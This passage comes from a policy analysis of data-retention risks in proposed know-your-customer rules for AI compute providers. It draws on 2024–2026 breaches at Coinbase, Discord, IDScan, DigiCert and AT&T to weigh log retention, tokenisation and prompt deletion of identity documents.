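Thieves can also steal stored customer records. The Global Network Initiative warned in 2024 that the US proposal would make cloud companies a target, and breaches between 2024 and 2026 give that warning some support. Criminals bribed support staff to copy passports, tried to ransom photographs of identity documents and sold scans of driving licences online. The evidence is indirect, because none of these companies was a compute provider that kept records only because a government required it. The cases give better evidence of which records thieves want and how many of those records the companies could already have deleted.

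### Thefts from AI cloud companies in 2026

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, somebody used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected account and billing information and, for a few accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". On 24 October an intruder broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' machines. A person familiar with the second breach said it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. The article does not say how many customers were affected.

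This case is closest to the Berlin start-up's situation, because the start-up's provider would hold the same kind of account data alongside its training data and half-finished model. Losing the model would probably hurt the company more than losing its billing address, though the three engineers might see it differently if the account data also included copies of their passports.

Breaches at other cloud companies exposed, or may have exposed, access keys, the codes that let people and software log in. Nvidia told customers of Brev, its cloud development platform, that unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October might have exposed keys to their machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. Nvidia replaced the keys and found no misuse. At the hosting company Railway, thieves used customers' stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in AI charges,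 according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. A breach at the domain-name company easyDNS exposed customers' AWS keys, along with names, contact details and limited billing data, according to Arghire (2026), in *easyDNS Data Breach Impacts Customer Information*.

Access keys are probably what thieves most want from a compute provider, with or without a record-keeping law, because a stolen key gives them free computing at once. Identity checks would add a second target, identity records. These are harder to replace than a key, which a provider can reissue in minutes, because they contain details such as a date of birth that a customer cannot change.

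### Identity documents

In a breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, criminals paid support workers outside the United States to copy customer records that the workers could open as part of their job. Coinbase (2025) told the US securities regulator that the data included names, addresses, images of passports and driving licences, partly hidden bank account numbers, balances and transaction histories. The breach began in December 2024 and affected 69,461 people, according to The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom.

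The files were valuable because they made fraudsters convincing. A caller who knows a customer's balance and latest transactions sounds like the exchange. In its *Notice of Data Breach*, Coinbase promised to reimburse eligible customers whom the criminals had tricked into sending money. It estimated the total cost, including repairs to its security, at $180 million to $400 million:

$180 million ÷ 69,461 ≈ $2,600 per person

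$400 million ÷ 69,461 ≈ $5,800 per person

A compute provider would probably lose less per person, because its customers' accounts don't hold money that a caller could persuade them to move.

Discord, a messaging service, disclosed in October 2025 that an intruder might have seen photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A contractor, 5CA, had used the photographs to review users' appeals about their age. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says the intruder also accessed IP addresses, purchase histories and the last four digits of payment card numbers, and wanted a ransom.

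SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million of the photographs. Discord disputed the hackers' numbers, which it saw as part of the extortion. BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025) reports that 5CA, the provider Discord blamed, denied that anyone had broken into its systems.

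The largest case involves IDScan, an American company that checks identity documents for car-rental firms, shops, cannabis dispensaries and other businesses. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's security news site, found a criminal service called Nexus selling what the service said were scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) confirmed that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September 2026.

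A later filing listed 13 million people, according to Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*. Repeated scans of the same licence might explain part of the difference, but people would have needed about 12 scans each:

153 million ÷ 13 million ≈ 12

The sellers' total of 153 million scans seems plausible, since a blank search on Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or some 172 million records of all kinds. IDScan knew of no misuse, although criminals had already put the scans on sale. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by 10 September the company faced several lawsuits and an FBI inquiry.

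DigiCert's breach is the best comparison for a customer-identification rule. DigiCert issues the digital certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website, and it checks business customers before issuing them. In February 2025 the company moved an internal system out of its protected network and accidentally left it open to the internet. Somebody created an account and accessed customer records between 27 June and 2 July 2026. The records included names, business contact details and, for some customers, passports, driving licences or utility bills (Greig, 2026, *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info*).

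DigiCert has not said how many customers the breach affected, and it knows of no misuse. Some social media users worried that the thieves could link a person's passport to particular certificates. Customer records stolen from a compute provider would similarly link a named engineer to the machines they control.

### Contact details and call records

Two other breaches involved records without identity documents or message content. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which tracked use of OpenAI's website for API customers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations down to the city, browser details and account identifiers, but does not give the number of people affected. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned that criminals could use the data to send convincing fake messages, but reported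 no such fraud.

In April 2024 intruders downloaded records of calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, about 110 million people. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that AT&T kept the records in an online database that needed only a username and password, and that some of the data could help show where a call was made. According to the company filing that Computer Weekly quotes, the records covered May to October 2022 and one day in January 2023, and did not include the content of any call or text.

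US senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to AT&T that the data could give criminals, spies and stalkers "a logbook of the communications and activities" of its customers. They pointed out that anyone can easily find the name behind a telephone number. Their letter cites no documented cases of stalking or fraud. Such harm would be hard to trace to a single breach.

### Whether the companies had to keep the records

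Little of the stolen data seems to have been there because a law required it.

| Breach | Did the company still need the records? | Did a rule require it to keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Account data, yes; document images, doubtful after the check | Identity records, yes; images, less clear |
| Discord | Photographs, only until it had decided the appeal | Probably not |
| IDScan | Usually not once the client had its answer | Usually not |
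| DigiCert | Unclear | Industry rules, for at least two years |
| OpenAI and Mixpanel | Names were hardly necessary for measuring website use | No |
| AT&T | Doubtful so long after billing | Very little, if any |

US anti-money-laundering rules require financial companies to identify their customers and generally to keep the records for five years. Banks must record a description of each identity document, such as its type, number and expiry date, but don't have to keep a copy. Coinbase isn't a bank and is also regulated by states, so its duties differ. The bank rule still shows that a government can require identity checks without requiring companies to store passport images.

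The certificate industry's baseline rules, which browser companies enforce, require DigiCert to keep evidence of its checks for at least two years after it last relied on that evidence or the certificate expired, whichever is later. The 2024 US proposal would set a similar retention period. DigiCert is the strongest support for the prediction because it collected identity papers under rules set by others, stored them and then lost them in a breach. *DigiCert confirms customer data breach following 16-month security lapse* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes the records as archived. Their age is not public, so DigiCert may have been free to delete some of them.

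A federal rule required telephone companies such as AT&T to keep billing records of long-distance calls for 18 months. The rule probably did not cover calls on flat-rate mobile plans. Even if it did, by 14 April 2024, when the theft began, it no longer applied to calls made before 14 October 2022. It therefore required AT&T to keep at most the last 18 days of the six months of stolen records, plus the day in January.

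IDScan also kept scans for a long time. Krebs found a scan of his own licence on Nexus, dated June 2025, when he had rented a car. If IDScan is right that the intruder first got in on 4 April 2026, the company still had the scan more than nine months later. If, as the sellers said, they had been copying data for over a year, they might have taken it sooner. Caesars Entertainment, a casino company, said it had stopped using IDScan's service by February 2025 and had never authorised IDScan to keep its data. IDScan told Caesars that the breach should not affect it.

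### What 1,800 log entries reveal

Krebs's investigation also showed that scan timestamps can reveal when people travelled and who was with them. He searched Nexus for friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine of their licences. All nine people confirmed that they had travelled on or very near the date attached to their scan. The times on his own scan and his mother's were seconds apart because they had handed their licences to the same rental clerk together.

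The Berlin start-up's 1,800 log entries would reveal much more. The number of different user names gives the size of the technical team, which is three. Suppose one engineer's 600 entries fall into these groups:

| Entries | Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | Daytime on weekdays, from an address that the other two engineers also use | The office |
| 160 | Evenings and weekends, from an address that nobody else uses | Home |
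| 60 | Three days in a row, from an address in Lisbon | A trip |

An IP address is imprecise by itself, but the engineer's internet company can match it to a street address. So can anyone with another stolen file that lists the same IP address with a name and address. Such files do circulate, since the Discord breach involved IP addresses and contact details. Thieves who combine two leaks can learn more than either company might expect from its own leak.

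Twenty entries spread over a ten-hour day are about half an hour apart on average, so one day's entries show when the engineer started and stopped work to within roughly half an hour. A month of entries shows the engineer's routine. Entries at three in the morning suggest that something broke, and a user name that disappears for good probably means that person has left.

The log can also reveal a training run. Providers commonly install GPUs in servers of eight, so the start-up would rent eight servers. Eight start commands within a minute on 6 June and eight stop commands on 27 June would suggest a run of 21 days. If the entries also name the type of machine, a competitor could estimate the computing, again assuming 40 percent utilisation:

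64 × 21 × 24 = 32,256 GPU-hours

32,256 × 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a 15-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The competitor would know roughly how large a model to expect, and when, without seeing any code.

This has limits. If the start-up routes all its connections through a VPN, the log shows the same address for everyone and hides their locations, but it still shows the times. Many German home connections change address regularly, which makes the pattern messier. Scheduled software may also send the commands to start and stop machines.

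Shortening or removing the IP addresses would do far more to conceal location than recording fewer actions. One entry per engineer per day, or 90 a month instead of 1,800, would still show the trip to Lisbon and the size of the team.

### Who is most exposed

A stolen log would be merely unpleasant for most engineers, but it could endanger an exiled journalist who rents a server in Berlin to publish material that a government wants to suppress, because it might show which city the journalist lives in and when they are at home. The user names could also identify members of a dissident group. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told KrebsOnSecurity that the licence scans threatened people fleeing domestic violence and people in witness protection, who cannot easily change their faces.

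Sole traders are more exposed than companies because their business address is often their home. The start-up's 30 percent shareholder would be similarly exposed under the US proposal. Companies with trade secrets have the most to lose if a breach reveals when they were working or exposes any training data or models on the same machines.

The two start-ups' engineers would also have different chances of hearing about a theft. Under the GDPR, a provider must report a breach of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell the people themselves if the risk is high. Ohio's breach law covers specific items, such as a name with a Social Security number, a driving licence number or a usable card number. The theft of an access log would not trigger it, so the Ohio engineers might never find out. Public lists of American breaches therefore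 probably undercount stolen logs.

### Payment cards and tokens

The card networks' Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) already restricts what a provider can store. Companies agree to the standard by contract so they can accept cards, but it is not a law.

| Card data | May an ordinary merchant store it after the payment goes through? |
|---|---|
| Full card number | Yes, for a business or legal reason, if the stored number is unreadable without a key or similar protection |
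| Cardholder's name and expiry date | Yes, with protection |
| Three- or four-digit security code | No, even if encrypted |
| PIN, or the full data from the chip or magnetic stripe | No, even if encrypted |

Many companies avoid storing the full number through tokenisation, which works like this:

1. The customer types the card number into a form that belongs to a payment company, so the number never reaches the compute provider.
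2. The payment company stores the number and gives the provider a token, a string of characters that stands for the card.
3. The provider files the token with the last four digits and the expiry date.
4. To collect the monthly bill, the provider sends the token and the amount, and the payment company charges the card.

A thief normally can't use a stolen payment token to shop elsewhere, because it works only through the provider's account with the payment company. Discord's breach shows the benefit of storing less card data. The intruder could access the last four digits of cards, but not full numbers or security codes. Those four digits aren't enough to make purchases, though they can make a fake support call more believable.

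A duty to obtain full card numbers would remove the protection that comes from storing only tokens. A provider that now holds one token for each of its 10,000 customers would have to hold 10,000 card numbers that thieves could use, and meet many more of the card networks' security requirements. PCI DSS would allow this, since it permits storage that the law requires.

The US proposal probably doesn't require providers to store full card numbers. It also accepts customer or transaction identifiers, so a token and the name of the payment company should be enough. An investigator would then have to make a second request, asking the payment company which card the token represents, but this seems worthwhile because tokens keep card numbers out of thousands of providers' files. Cautious providers might still collect full numbers unless the final rule explicitly allowed tokens.

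### Cryptocurrency wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet address can be the most revealing kind of payment record, because on public networks such as Bitcoin and Ethereum everyone can see every payment to and from it. People usually stay private only because the address carries no name, and a provider's file links it to one.

If the Berlin start-up paid from the wallet that holds its main funds, anyone with the stolen file could look up its balance and follow its payments to other suppliers before and after the rental. The start-up can cancel a stolen card, but it cannot delete the wallet's history. If it moves its money to a new address, that transfer is visible too.

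Storing a transaction identifier instead of the address gives no protection here, because the public record of the transaction includes the paying address. The start-up could pay from a separate wallet that holds little else, although the payment that funded it may be traceable to the main wallet. It could also pay through an exchange or a payment company. The provider would then store only that company's invoice number, and investigators could ask the company for the rest.

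The same visibility helps the police. After its breach, Coinbase and its partners tagged the criminals' wallet addresses so that the authorities could track the stolen money. A wallet address in a compute provider's file could link a rented attack server to a ransom payment, even if the attacker had signed up with a false name. Wallet addresses are therefore better evidence than most identity details in the file, but also more intrusive for honest customers.

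### What investigators gain from the records

Access logs can protect customers as well as expose them. If a thief in another country uses the Berlin start-up's stolen key, the log can record the unfamiliar address, the time of each action and the machines the thief started. The start-up needs those entries to dispute the bill, and Railway's customers might have needed similar ones to dispute their share of the $740,000. Coinbase's own monitoring had caught support workers opening files without a business reason months before the ransom email arrived. It could not have done so without a record of who opened which files.

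The breaches also suggest how long security logs need to last. IDScan learned of its intruder on about 1 September 2026 and traced the first access to 4 April, 150 days earlier. If the logs had gone back only 90 days, to 3 June, investigators would have missed the first two months. Coinbase received its ransom email more than four months after the thefts began. DigiCert closed the hole on 2 July but did not confirm that anybody had reached customer records until 19 October, 109 days later.

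These cases support keeping security logs for about six months, or perhaps a year to allow for slower discoveries, but not for two years after an account closes. Companies have their own reasons to keep these logs, so the cases are weak evidence for a legal mandate. As far as the companies' statements show, none of the investigations depended on having a scan of a customer's passport.

### Which safeguards cut the loss most

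Deleting proof documents soon after the check protects customers more than any other measure except exempting them from the rule, as a computing threshold would. Suppose the Berlin start-up's shareholder sends a passport scan and the start-up closes its account after a month. If the provider keeps the scan for two years after the closure, as in the US proposal, thieves have about 760 days to steal it. Recording the result of the check and deleting the scan after a week would shorten that to seven days, which cuts the exposure by about 99 percent whatever the daily chance of a breach.

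The provider could not re-examine a deleted scan if it later suspected a forgery, but it could keep the scans of doubtful cases for longer. Prompt deletion also gives less protection against an intruder who stays for months and copies each document as it arrives. Nexus added nearly 400,000 licences in one day, which suggests a continuing theft of this kind.

Shorter retention periods matter most for logs. The newest record stolen from AT&T was 15 months old, so a 12-month limit would have deleted all the stolen records before the theft. A compute provider could sensibly keep full log entries for six months, then only the country and date for another six. The reduced entries would still show an engineer's trip to Lisbon as a trip to Portugal, but not the engineer's home address or working hours.

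IP addresses stored as scrambled codes, or "hashes", can still be recovered unless the provider mixes in a secret key and stores that key somewhere else. IPv4, the older and still common type of address, has only 2<sup>32</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Without a secret key, a thief with one GPU could hash all of them in seconds and look for matches.

Encryption has a similar weakness if the key is stored with the data, or if staff can open the files anyway. It would not have stopped Coinbase's bribed support workers, who could see customer records because their job required it. It works much better for records that a provider keeps only because the law requires it, since nobody needs them day to day. The provider could encrypt each old entry with a public key, which can lock data but not unlock it, while an independent trustee held the matching private key. To read the records,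 a thief would have to break into both organisations. After a valid legal demand, the trustee would help to open the records of one account. The trustee could lose the key, so this arrangement would need a backup, and customers would have to trust another organisation.

Payment card tokens are an easy improvement because they are already widely used, but identity tokens are less settled. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, expected the breach to renew debate about whether encrypted vaults and tokenised identity records should replace stored images. An identity-checking company could send the compute provider a token as proof that it had seen a valid German passport in the right name. If the checking company keeps the passport image, however, the risk of a breach moves from the provider to that company.

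Most of these breaches involved outside companies or their staff. Weiss and Roberts (2025) describe the Coinbase breach, which began with overseas support agents, as the biggest security incident in that company's history. Using fewer contractors would reduce the number of places from which records can be stolen. But it would not have helped DigiCert, which exposed one of its own systems, and a small GPU cloud may store passport copies less securely than a specialist contractor would.

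A customer-identification rule would probably lead small providers to hire specialists, because few could build their own checks cheaply. One specialist might then hold documents from hundreds of providers' customers, which would make it a more tempting target than any single provider. IDScan, an identity-checking company, says its systems perform more than 21 million checks a month at over 20,000 locations. *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC* (Arlazarov, 2026) argues for designing identity checks so that third parties receive and store as little as possible. A government could write this into the rule by requiring the specialist to return a result and delete the document within days.
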